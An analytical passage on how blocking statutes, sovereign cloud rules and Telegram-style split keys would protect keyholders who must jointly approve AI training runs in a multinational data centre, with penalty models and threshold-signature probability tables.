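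These rules allow French companies to run American software. Bleu, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's, and S3NS, which Thales controls, uses Google's. The arrangement resembles the German trusteeship, except that the French company operates the whole service instead of supervising an American operator. Amazon, by contrast, owns its European Sovereign Cloud. The French government said in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale that this service would have to meet the same SecNumCloud criteria as any other, including those on foreign law. As long as Amazon owns it outright, the service would appear to exceed the 24% limit.

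A certified provider has a better answer to an American court than Microsoft France had when it testified to the French Senate. The court may have no authority over the provider, and the American supplier may have no access to the data. Neither argument depends on the French blocking statute, which foreign judges have mostly discounted.

### What sovereign clouds leave exposed

A French company that runs American software depends on the supplier for updates. It can test an update before installing it, but finding a deliberate flaw in a very large program is hard. It also can't safely refuse updates for long, because newly discovered flaws would go unrepaired. If the American government barred the supplier from sending updates, the service would keep working at first but gradually become easier to break into. The rule on turning to two other companies may not help much, since only Microsoft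 can lawfully supply new versions of its software.

Remote support could also expose customers' data to foreign orders. ANSSI allows a certified provider to support its customers from outside the EU, as long as it lists what the support staff can do and controls and supervises their access from within the EU. An engineer in Seattle helping a customer in Lille could receive an order from an American court. How much the engineer could hand over would depend on what the supervisor in France let them see.

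Export controls and sanctions are harder to guard against, because they can stop a service without anyone touching its data. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act addresses this risk. As Geist describes it, the proposal has four levels of assurance. The third, meant to be suitable for EU classified information, excludes providers controlled by a non-EU country unless the Commission has designated that country as an associate. An associated country must not obstruct the supply of advanced technology or have laws that make providers degrade their service or enforce sanctions that European law does not accept as legitimate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, has argued that no major technology-producing country meets these conditions.

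A data centre with keyholders would be exposed in the same way. Even if all five keyholders approved a training run, the United States could still prevent it by stopping the supply of chips, spare parts or software. This would have much the same effect as forcing the keyholders to refuse, but a blocking statute addressed to them could not stop it because they would not be involved.

### Encryption keys outside the provider

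A customer can also encrypt its data before storing it and keep the key. Deutsche Telekom's *Data protection and data stewardship in Microsoft online services* advertises such encryption for Microsoft's cloud, with only the customer holding the key and Microsoft never able to decrypt the data. An American order to Microsoft would then produce an unreadable file, no matter how little weight the judge gave German law. *Mitigating the risk of US surveillance for public sector services*, which draws on Dutch and Swedish cases, finds that European public bodies can reduce the legal problems of using American clouds through technical, organisational and contractual measures.

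The protection is strongest while the data is in storage. To search a database or train an AI model, a computer normally has to decrypt the data, and a provider that controls the computer may be able to copy it then. Some chips reduce this risk by keeping data encrypted in memory while they work on it, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker. If the maker is American, the United States has another company it can pressure.

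Keeping the key away from the provider also makes the customer the obvious target for a court order. The engineer in Tallinn who backed up her share with a cloud company could encrypt the backup with a password that only she knew. Neither the company nor a court with power over the company could then read the share, but a court with power over the engineer could still demand the share from her.

### Telegram's split keys

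The messaging service Telegram claims to have done something close to what designers of keyholder schemes propose. It stores most conversations, which it calls "cloud chats", on its own servers. *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024) explains that end-to-end encryption, where only the people in a conversation have the keys, is off by default and unavailable for groups.

According to Telegram's *End-to-End Encryption FAQ*, the company stores cloud chats in several countries, in data centres that different legal entities control, and splits the decryption keys into parts that it never keeps in the same place as the data they protect. As a result, the company says, "several court orders from different jurisdictions are required" to force it to give up any of this data, and it has disclosed "0 bytes" to third parties.

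No public test seems to have confirmed this, and the FAQ itself gives a reason to doubt it. When a user logs in on a new phone, all the old cloud chats appear immediately, so Telegram's system must be able to combine the key parts it needs without anyone in each country approving. In a genuine threshold scheme, three separate people would have to agree each time. A court with power over the people who run Telegram's system might not need to collect the parts, because it could order those people to open the chats the way the system already does.

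The Russian communications regulator demanded the keys to Telegram users' conversations in mid-2017, and when Telegram refused, a Moscow court ordered the service blocked, Fortune (2018) reported. The company operated from outside Russia, and its founder, Pavel Durov, had left the country in 2014, so distance probably explains the refusal better than split keys do.

Telegram's record elsewhere was less consistent. In 2018 it adopted a privacy policy that let it disclose some data about terrorism suspects. In RFE/RL's *Telegram CEO Defends New Privacy Policy, Says User Data Still Safe*, Durov said the company had not yet done so. Android Police later cited a Der Spiegel report that Telegram had answered several requests from Germany's federal police about people suspected of terrorism or child abuse.

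French police arrested Durov, who is also a French citizen, at an airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. The accusations included refusing to give the authorities information they had requested. A month later he announced that Telegram would respond to valid legal requests by disclosing the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules, no longer only those of terrorism suspects.

There is no public sign that France obtained the contents of any cloud chats this way, so the arrest did not directly test the split keys. But the timing suggests that France changed the company's policy by detaining the only person who could give instructions to all its offices. Splitting keys among countries does little good if every keyholder works for the same person.

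### Being forbidden and being unable

A home state can lift a legal ban when keeping it becomes too damaging, as Switzerland did for the UBS files. Lifting a ban would not have given Microsoft access to the German data, because the obstacle was technical. To get around a technical obstacle, a government has to find someone else who can comply or order someone to change the system.

The inability to comply also has to be real, and the company may have to prove it. Nuctech's subsidiaries lost partly because they had not explained why they couldn't open the mailboxes in China. A keyholder would do better with a hardware token designed never to reveal the share inside it. She could use the manufacturer's documentation to show a judge that she can use the share but cannot hand over a copy.

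The court could still order her to surrender the token or to use it, and she must be able to use her share to remain a keyholder. But if the threshold is three, she can truthfully tell the court that her approval alone will not start a training run. This is how inability helps her most, because a state that cannot reach two other keyholders has less reason to punish her.

It doesn't help her against an order to withhold approval, because she can always comply with that order by doing nothing. If a foreign state forbids her to sign, she needs either a law that forbids her to obey, such as the EU's Regulation 2271/96, or three other keyholders willing to approve the run without her.

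## When a blocking statute changes a keyholder's choice, and who then decides

A keyholder facing conflicting demands from two governments needs to know how likely each is to punish her and who could release her from either demand. The table compares seven laws on these points.

| Law | What it forbids | Who can lift the ban | Maximum penalty | Known enforcement | Key share or its use | Result when tested |
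|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 48 and transfer rules | Giving personal data to foreign authorities without a legal basis | A treaty; otherwise the company judges for itself | €20 million or 4% of turnover | No known fine under Article 48 | Rarely the share; not its use | No court ruling; Microsoft France could not guarantee a refusal |
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in mainland China to foreign courts or police | The competent Chinese authorities | 5 million yuan and loss of licences | Little evidence of any | The share; seldom its use | American courts mostly ordered disclosure; Nuctech gave in |
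| China's Decree 835 | Carrying out foreign measures that the justice ministry declares unlawful | Ministry of Justice | Fines, limits on trade and travel, possible prosecution | Two announcements; no public prohibition order by August 2026 | Both, once the ministry acts | No court ruling |
| French law of 1968 | Giving foreign authorities sensitive business or technical information, or evidence | A treaty | Six months in prison or €18,000; €90,000 for companies | One known conviction | Probably the share; not its use | Judges mostly ordered disclosure; Canada charged OVHcloud |
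| Swiss Criminal Code, Article 271 | Official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil | The federal department concerned | Three years in prison in ordinary cases | 35 sanctions, 1976–2017 | Possibly the share; probably not its use | The United States withdrew its UBS summons but got most of what it wanted by treaty |
| EU Regulation 2271/96 | Obeying listed American sanctions | European Commission | Set nationally; €500,000 in Germany | One German case from 2009 to 2015, later dropped | Refusals to use it, if the sanctions are listed | SWIFT cut off Iranian banks; Telekom lost to Bank Melli |
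| China's blocking rules of 2021 | Obeying American sanctions on five refineries | Ministry of Commerce | A warning or a fine of unspecified size | No known penalty under the order | Refusals to use it, for those refineries | Effect on banks and traders unclear |

The maximum penalties are a poor guide to the risk, because most of these laws have seldom led to punishment. China's sparse enforcement record may understate the risk there, since Debevoise notes that China had punished foreign companies for compliance before it issued its first blocking order.

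Article 36 is also limited to data. CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025) counts most evidence as data but excludes physical objects and witnesses' testimony. If the engineer in Shenzhen memorised a password and recited it in a foreign court, she might therefore not breach Article 36, though China's rules on judicial assistance could still apply.

### A model of the penalties

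Suppose a keyholder cares only about punishment. She should refuse a foreign order when:

chance of punishment at home × its size > chance of punishment abroad × its size

A small company in Lyon, for example, might hold a key share and receive an American order to surrender it. The maximum French fine is €90,000, and we assume a 1% chance that France prosecutes the company and imposes the whole fine. We also assume a 90% chance of an American contempt fine of $50,000 a day, the amount the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set for each Chinese bank. For simplicity, we treat a euro as worth a dollar.

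On these assumptions, obeying costs the company an average of €900, while refusing costs $45,000 a day, about fifty times as much on the first day. Even if the French fine were certain, two days of contempt fines would cost as much. An American judge would probably fine a small company less than a bank, but even at an assumed $1,000 a day, one day of refusing would cost about as much as obeying.

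The bill before the French parliament would raise the maximum fine to at least €5 million. If the chance of prosecution stayed at 1%, obeying would cost €50,000 on average, or about one day of contempt at the banks' rate. With a 50% chance of the full €5 million fine, obeying would cost €2.5 million on average, and the company should refuse unless it expected the American fines to last more than 55 days. If those fines were $1,000 a day, refusing would cost less than obeying for over seven years.

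A likely penalty at home may also make punishment abroad less likely, because American judges consider it when deciding whether to excuse a refusal. If the threat of a French penalty reduced the chance of contempt from 90% to an assumed 40%, the company could keep refusing at the banks' rate for 125 days instead of 55.

Holding out for a while and then giving in is usually the worst choice, because the company pays the American fines and still risks the French fine. Waiting makes sense if a treaty request or an appeal might end the demand, and it costs less if the court suspends the fines in the meantime, as the judge did for the Chinese banks.

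### What the model leaves out

American courts can jail people for contempt, and some blocking statutes also carry prison terms. It is hard to put a monetary value on time in prison, and two keyholders facing the same odds might reasonably choose differently if only one of them had small children.

Travel restrictions also affect people unequally. Rotstein notes that a European company sued under Helms-Burton may breach the EU regulation just by taking part in the case, but if it stays away, it may lose by default and be excluded from the United States. The engineer in Shenzhen might fear Decree 835's travel limits more than any fine. A company in Europe with no Chinese assets has less to fear, and Mei calls enforcement against such companies "largely symbolic".

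Losing a market can cost a business far more than a fine, as the threat to one Chinese bank's dollar accounts showed. Some penalties under home-country law also grow with the size of the business. Reed Smith puts the maximum fine for giving personal information to a foreign court without Chinese approval at about $7.8 million or 5% of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $1 billion could therefore owe $50 million for disclosing a log of approvals, equal to a thousand days of the banks' contempt fines.

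People can sometimes reduce their chance of being caught. According to Fortune, Chinese banks can deal with the sanctioned refineries in yuan, which makes the payments less visible to American authorities. A keyholder can't hide her choice as easily, because the data centre's operator will know whether she approved a run.

The model also leaves out conscience. A keyholder might refuse an order because she thinks a run is dangerous, whatever the consequences for her, or obey one because she agrees with it. She might also think, as Fraser does about OVHcloud, that people should obey a law even if prosecutors seldom enforce it, in which case a 1% chance of prosecution wouldn't affect her choice.

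### The ban as a way to tie one's own hands

The calculation above treats the foreign pressure as fixed, but a government that expects a keyholder to refuse may not press her at all. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains how people can gain by making themselves unable to give way. In its example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

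The essay became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling later quoted the essay's main idea in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

The same tactic can protect people from threats. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock, so a robber has nothing to gain by threatening the driver. A blocking statute could protect a keyholder in a similar way. If American officials knew that she would go to prison for surrendering her share, they might approach her government instead, or give up.

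For this to work, the demanding state must know about the ban before committing itself. The ban on Nuctech cooperating with the EU investigation came too late, after the company had handed over data. Schelling also warned that two sides may commit themselves to incompatible positions, and this is roughly what happened between Canada and France over OVHcloud. A court may find it particularly hard to back down, because other foreign companies would then expect the same treatment.

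The demanding state must also believe that the home state will enforce the ban. French legislators made this hard to believe from the start. Rakoff (2014), in *Motorola Corporation, et al v. Uzan, et al*, quotes the parliamentary report that recommended the law's present form. The report described the ban as a legal excuse that would help companies gain time and "raise the conflict to a governmental level". According to the report, the penalties would apply only in the unlikely event that a company declined to use the excuse.

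Motorola was looking for money hidden by the Uzan family, who owed it more than $2 billion, and had served nearly identical subpoenas on many banks. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, therefore had to compare several countries' bans on disclosure. He ordered the banks to produce records from France, where he saw no sign that the authorities punished companies for obeying foreign courts. He refused to order production from Switzerland because he thought it seriously enforced its banking secrecy law. Official statistics showed 28 prosecutions between 1987 and 1996, and a former bank employee had received a three-year sentence in 2013 for helping German tax collectors.

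Rakoff reversed his earlier decision to protect records in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, partly because nobody could identify a prosecution in either country for obeying a foreign court. He had also learned that Jordan's banking law has an exception for disclosures ordered by a judicial authority. Still, the ruling is unusually good evidence that enforcement matters, because one judge was considering much the same request under four countries' laws.

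The engineer in Zurich should not rely too heavily on it. Rakoff declined to give Article 271 the same respect as banking secrecy. He wrote that, according to the Swiss justice department, a bank would not commit a crime under that article by obeying an American order to search its Swiss branches for account records. That is hard to reconcile with the Swiss government's position in the UBS case. The engineer would need an official opinion about her own situation, because evidence of how Article 271 is generally enforced might not persuade an American judge.

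Finally, the ban must be hard to lift. Schelling saw that the seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so a commitment of this kind may only "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". The United States similarly turned to the Swiss authorities when it pressed them for UBS's client files. Schelling suggested that a buyer could make bets with several people, because bringing them all into the negotiation might cost too much. Having keyholders in several countries offers a similar advantage, since the demanding state may have to persuade several governments.

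### What would make courts take the bans seriously

American courts discount foreign bans partly because the bans are weakly enforced. Sant argues that judges also overvalue their own work. They often count the American interest in deciding cases in American courts, which is present in every lawsuit, so the foreign law starts at a disadvantage.

Judges sometimes also decide for a foreign government what its interests are. In a lawsuit accusing Arab Bank of helping to finance terrorism, American courts reasoned that Jordan and Lebanon valued fighting terrorism above bank secrecy. Jordan objected in its first brief to an American court. The US government agreed that the lower courts had given too little weight to foreign interests. It added that the courts had misread an agreement that concerned official requests between states, not demands from private litigants.

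Sant proposes changing the comity test or making litigants try the Hague Convention first. Lauren Park, in the *Fordham International Law Journal*, suggests that foreign governments should consider how far they are prepared to enforce their own bans. Stricter enforcement would probably persuade more judges but, as with the French law, would first hurt the people the ban is meant to protect.

A detailed official letter would be a less painful way to persuade a judge. King & Wood Mallesons describe a case in which a local Chinese commerce bureau wrote that the defendants were "expected to comply" with China's data laws. The American court was not persuaded, because the bureau did not explain how likely punishment was. A keyholder should ask her government for a letter naming the key share, the law that protects it and the penalty she would face.

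Even an unenforced ban can make some difference. HaystackID's *Addressing Cross-Border Discovery* discusses a lawsuit against the Chinese company DiDi, in which the court accepted that Article 36 probably forbade disclosure. The court still ordered DiDi to say more about inquiries the government had made into its data security before it went public, because that information was highly relevant. But the paper also reports that the court rejected other requests for data in China. A ban may therefore protect information that a court can do without, but it would be much harder to protect a key share that a government needs to run a powerful AI system.

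Rakoff respected Swiss secrecy partly because Switzerland had recently helped the United States pursue tax evaders, which suggested to him that it did not use secrecy merely to shield them. China's reputation had the opposite effect in the case of the three banks. Zagaris (2019) records that the US Justice Department went to China twice in 2018 to complain about unanswered treaty requests. Courts therefore seem most willing to respect a ban if the home state punishes unauthorised disclosure but regularly grants official requests. A ban the government can easily lift is a weak commitment in Schelling's sense. Such a ban may give the keyholder more protection from foreign courts, but it also gives her own government more control over the result.

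### Who can lift the ban

Under most of the laws in the table, a ministry or similar body has wide discretion to lift the ban, which gives the home state something to bargain with. When China blocked the American sanctions on its refineries, it was also protecting its oil supply, according to CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions*. A government can trade its permission for concessions on tariffs or chips, and the keyholder may never learn why the government lifted the ban.

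Discretion also makes the ban hard to predict. Transnational Litigation Blog reports that an American judge expected Chinese companies to refuse any transfer Article 36 might cover, whereas a Chinese legal expert thought the authorities would approve the vast majority of the evidence requested in a lawsuit by Facebook. Sometimes the demanding state can end the conflict instead. Squire Patton Boggs advises companies caught by the refinery order to consider asking China for an exemption or the US Treasury's sanctions office for a licence.

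If a treaty lifts the ban, as under the French law, the home state learns what foreign authorities want and can expect similar help in return. The keyholder knows the procedure in advance but may not be able to control what happens afterwards. Mondaq (2010) describes five boxes of Air France documents covered by the French blocking statute. American prosecutors obtained them lawfully under a treaty. Private plaintiffs then demanded the same boxes, and an American court ordered Air France to hand them over, although the airline wanted the plaintiffs to make their own request under the Hague Convention. A treaty on key shares would need to specify what the receiving state could do with them, and for how long.

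Independent courts make it harder for a government to trade away a keyholder's protection in private, because they can demand reasons and hear the keyholder's side. IADC's *No More Safe Harbour* reports that in 2014 a French appeal court in Nancy, citing the blocking statute, refused to make a former French subsidiary produce documents and suggested using the Hague Convention. Court review also helps the home state, since foreign judges may trust a decision that its own judges have reviewed. But a court may rule too late, and parliament can change the law after a ruling it dislikes, as happened to the UBS customers.

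None of the seven laws creates a ban that nobody can lift. If a parliament passed a law with no exceptions, the country's diplomats could honestly tell a foreign government that they had no power to help. Schelling observed that American negotiators gain a similar advantage when Congress has limited their authority and cannot change the law in time. But the home state could not cooperate in an emergency, such as when a foreign government needed a key share to shut down a stolen AI system. Parliament could also repeal the ban later. Even a constitutional ban might not stop a foreign court, since Sant found that some American judges had ordered people to violate rights protected by foreign constitutions.

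### Whether a second government's veto is a real check

Defenders of blocking statutes can reply that these laws are meant to move the decision to the home state, as the French parliamentary report openly stated. A keyholder alone is poorly placed to resist a foreign state, but her government has diplomats and can retaliate. If two governments must agree before anyone can use her share, neither can take it by threatening her in secret.

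Some evidence supports this view. The Swiss ban probably led to better terms for UBS's customers, and SWIFT's move to Europe gave the EU a say over American requests. Even when a home state eventually agrees to a foreign demand, the delay may give a data centre time to cancel a threatened key share.

But a veto is only useful if the home state is willing to use it. Switzerland gave way when it feared for its largest bank. An allied home state may also want the same thing as the government making the demand. If both wanted an AI system for their armed forces, the home state's approval would be a formality.

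Rival governments are more likely to block each other, but they may also want the system for themselves. China might well stop an American attempt to use the Shenzhen engineer's key share, then order her to use it for China. None of the seven laws forbids the home state from doing that. To be free to decide for herself, she would need a law that bound her own government as well as foreign ones, and courts independent enough to enforce it.

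## Five keyholders for an AI data centre: a worked example

Researchers have described most parts of a data centre controlled by keyholders in several countries, in enough detail to test how much blocking statutes would help.

### Proposals for joint control of AI chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests that several parties could share control of the "start switch" for risky training runs. The chips would process a workload only after every party had signed it cryptographically. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. As a precedent, some nuclear weapons have locks that open only when several authorised people take part.

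Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. They worried that anyone with a veto could block useful progress as well as dangerous runs. The keyholders would also need to know enough about a run to judge its risks, even if the developer wanted to keep the details secret.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives more engineering detail. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that checks the chip's work and enforces rules. The chip's owner or a group of states could set those rules.

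Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how states might share that power. A few major states or blocs would all have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a valid version would lock down. A majority could extend the existing rules, so one state could not threaten the others with a lockdown by refusing to sign. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar design, in which chips stop working unless they keep receiving signed licences, but it leaves open who should decide whether to issue them.

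Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agreement under which chips would have a built-in requirement for joint approval of large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies the idea to finished models, so that several parties would have to act together to decrypt a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that rival states would verify together and use to check compliance without exposing each other's secrets.

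Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) names nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, that would each hold part of an encrypted model. Two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. They would also spread the data centres across their territories, and each would have access to kill switches. These precautions are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has succeeded.

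None of these works seems to discuss what happens if a court orders a keyholder to sign. Aarne and Petrie come closest, in a footnote predicting that a state with several representatives would have an incentive to force them to vote as a bloc. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which require an authority's approval before training, but it assesses only technical feasibility, not legal or sovereignty problems. Applying blocking statutes to keyholders is therefore an inference from the legal cases.

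### How many keyholders a state needs

Suppose the five keyholders are an American, the engineers in Lyon, Zurich and Shenzhen, and a fifth person in a country without a blocking statute. Each holds one share of a signing key, and any three can produce a signature the chips will accept. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) defines a secure scheme as one in which a group smaller than the threshold learns nothing extra by working together.

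A state that wants to force a training run to start needs *k* keyholders to approve it. To stop a run, it needs enough refusals to leave fewer than *k* of the *n* keyholders free to approve, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, the state needs three keyholders in either case.

Blocking a change in this example takes three refusals, because two would leave three people who can still approve it. It is easy to undercount by one. Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block a change at *n* − *k*, which would be two here.

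If every keyholder must approve a run, a single refusal stops it. The same weakness came up in 2016, when the cryptographer David Chaum proposed a messaging system in which nine servers in different countries would have to cooperate to identify a user. A critic in the cryptography mailing list thread *Chaum Has a Plan to End the Crypto War* replied that anyone could disable the system by cutting communications between any two of the servers.

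### The chance that one state obtains three approvals

Suppose the United States wants to start a run that all five keyholders would refuse if left alone. It can compel the American, so it needs two of the other four. Assume that, without blocking statutes, it has a 50% chance of compelling each of the keyholders in France, Switzerland and the fifth country, and a 10% chance of compelling the engineer in Shenzhen, who would be harder for American courts to reach. These figures are illustrative.

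The next case adds the blocking statutes and assumes that the United States demands the key shares themselves. Its assumed chance of success falls to 40% in France, where the law has led to one known conviction, to 20% in Switzerland, which enforces its law more often, and to 5% in China. The chance stays at 50% in the fifth country.

If the four outcomes are independent, the chance of getting at least two shares is 100% minus the chances of getting none and of getting exactly one:

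- Without statutes: 100% − 11.25% − 35% = 53.75%
- With statutes: 100% − 22.8% − 44.9% = 32.3%

On these assumptions, the statutes prevent about two in every five attempts that would otherwise succeed. But the United States could instead order the keyholders to sign and let them keep their shares. The French and Swiss laws probably do not cover such an order, so both chances return to 50%. China's Decree 835 could cover it if the justice ministry acted in time, so the chance in Shenzhen stays at 5%. The overall chance is then 52%, almost as high as without the statutes.

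France might also support the run. It could then lift its own ban and, if French law gave it the power, compel the engineer in Lyon. The United States would then need only one more approval. If the fifth country joined too, the three governments could start the run without anyone else.

| States acting together | No statutes | Statutes, order to surrender shares | Statutes, order to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
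| United States alone | 54% | 32% | 52% |
| United States and France | 78% | 62% | 76% |
| United States, France and the fifth country | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A blocking statute gives no protection against a coalition that includes the state that passed it. Forethought's project would face the same problem. Two thirds of its nine founding members is six, so the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, would need only one more country.

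The outcomes may not be independent either. A ruling against one keyholder could frighten the others, and a single crisis could lead several governments to give way at once.

### Choosing between two, three and four approvals

The data centre could change the threshold instead of relying on the law. An order to withhold approval falls outside the French and Swiss bans, much as an order to sign does, while Decree 835 could cover either. The same chances (50% in three countries and 5% in China) therefore apply to both kinds of order. The example again assumes that the United States acts alone and can always compel the American.

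| Threshold | Keyholders needed to force a run | Chance of forcing it | Keyholders needed to stop a run | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 2 | 88% | 4 | 14% |
| Three of five | 3 | 52% | 3 | 52% |
| Four of five | 4 | 14% | 2 | 88% |

Requiring four approvals instead of three makes it much harder for governments to force a training run through, but much easier for them to block one. An operator worried mainly about dangerous training runs should require four. An operator worried mainly about foreign sanctions against its customers should require two, though any two governments could then start a run by compelling their own keyholders.

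Using different thresholds for different decisions may avoid part of this trade-off. Aarne and Petrie, for example, require every state to sign new rules but only a majority to extend old ones. Suppose a new training run needs four approvals, but an approved run can continue as long as two keyholders renew its licence. Forcing a new run or halting an existing one would then take four keyholders. Two could still prevent a new run from starting, which seems acceptable if starting a dangerous run is worse than delaying a safe one. But halting a run that turns out to be dangerous would also take four.

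### What a state can do with the chips

The calculations assume that a state must go through the keyholders. But the host state, where the data centre stands, can stop a run without them by cutting off the electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on shutdown as a last resort, because an operator can switch off all the chips in a building from a single point.

A state may be able to do the same from abroad by ordering the company that runs the data centre to act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) observes that an operator's nationality can give its government a legal claim over a data centre in another country. Whether the claim leads to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. An American company operating in Zurich could therefore receive an order to shut down its data centre even if no keyholder received one.

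Starting a run without the keyholders is harder. If ordinary software in the data centre checks the signatures, the host state can order the operator to remove the check. If the chips check them, the state has to defeat the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design in which the chips can store only a public key, which verifies signatures but cannot make them, so seizing the chips would not reveal any keyholder's share.

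A state with a specialised laboratory could still alter the chips physically. Ansari considers this economically implausible for the thousands of chips in a large cluster and worries more about a state adding a back door during design or manufacture. That risk comes mainly from countries with influence over chip production, so the choice of supplier may matter as much as the choice of keyholders. Ansari also cites an estimate that chips with the necessary protection will take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

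Chips seized during a run would keep working until their licence expired. With a three-month licence, the state might have most of three months to finish training or to use a model already on the machines. Weekly licences would reduce that to a few days, but any three keyholders could then shut down the data centre within a week by refusing to renew. An illness or a broken token could also contribute to an accidental shutdown. Ansari lists unresponsive keyholders among the unsolved problems.

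### When the law is too slow or stops the wrong order

A blocking statute works best when the demanding state uses the courts. OVHcloud, for example, has held out for more than two years. But police can seize a hardware token in an afternoon, and a keyholder who travels is especially vulnerable to this. A ruling that the seizure was illegal would not undo a finished training run.

Her own government can also order her to sign. In the model, such an order is certain to succeed against the American, and the same would be true of the engineer in Shenzhen if China were the demanding state. Each home state therefore starts with one approval. If two of the five keyholders lived in one country, that country would start with two approvals and need only one more.

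The home state may also lift the ban at the demanding state's request, through a treaty or a minister's consent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that France does this and compels the engineer in Lyon to surrender her share. The United States then has a 47% chance of obtaining three shares, halfway between the 32% and 62% in the table. That is closer to the result with no statutes than to the result when France keeps its ban.

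A blocking statute can also obstruct an order that most people would want the keyholders to obey. Suppose criminals take over the data centre and use its models to attack hospitals, and an American court orders the keyholders to stop renewing the licence. If China's justice ministry had declared the order unlawful, the engineer in Shenzhen could not obey it without the ministry's consent. Halting the attack takes three refusals, so three of the other four keyholders would have to obey the court. If renewal needed only two keyholders, halting the attack would take four refusals, and all four of the others would have to obey.

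The ban covers only carrying out the foreign measure, so the engineer could still refuse because she objects to attacks on hospitals. But she might have to prove that this was her reason, as Telekom had to. A keyholder who fears being sued might sign while she takes legal advice.

Even without a legal conflict, joint approval can slow an emergency response. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for two people to approve sensitive operations on protected models and their keys, but it repeats a warning from the US standards agency NIST about situations where public safety requires an immediate response. In this example, the operator should be able to cut the power without asking the keyholders. That would make the data centre safer, but it would also let any government with authority over the operator force a shutdown.

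### Comparing the design choices

The designers could change who the keyholders are, starting from the 52% chance that the United States alone can force three signatures.

Spreading the shares across more rival states would make a dangerous run harder to force. If the fifth keyholder lived in a second country as hard for the United States to reach as China, the chance of a forced run would fall from 52% to 30%. But rivals of the United States would then hold two of the three refusals needed to stop any run, making it more likely that nothing gets approved.

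Another option is to avoid countries where a ministry alone decides whether to lift the ban. A strict version of this rule would exclude China. Replacing the engineer in Shenzhen with someone the United States had a 50% chance of compelling would raise the chance of three forced signatures to 69%. The rule protects against secret bargains but removes the keyholder who is hardest for the United States to reach. A better choice would be an equally hard-to-reach country whose courts must approve any exception, though such countries may be rare.

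The largest improvement comes from choosing keyholders with no property, employer or family in the demanding state and no need to travel there. If this cut the chance of the United States forcing a keyholder to sign from 50% to 20% in each of the three countries other than China, the chance of three forced signatures would fall from 52% to 12%. If one crisis made all three give way together, it would be about 20%. Also using a second rival country would lower the chance to about 7%, if the outcomes were independent.

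Such people are hard to find. Someone who knows enough to judge a training run may well have worked for an American company or want to attend conferences in California. The designers also have to guess which states will make demands, since a keyholder with no ties to the United States may have many to China. The designers could keep a pool of candidates and transfer a share to one of them when its holder's circumstances change.

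Finally, the system could notify all five keyholders as soon as the third signature arrives, but wait two weeks before starting the run. In that time, a keyholder who had signed under pressure could ask a court for protection, and the others could cancel her share and issue a new one. In the UBS case, two weeks might have been enough for a judge to stop the transfer.

The wait would not help if every government concerned supported the run, or if the host state could bypass the chips' checks. It would also delay urgent, legitimate work, such as training a model to defend against a new cyberattack. The designers could let a run start sooner if all five keyholders signed, since forcing all five to sign would be hardest. A decision to halt a run should take effect immediately.
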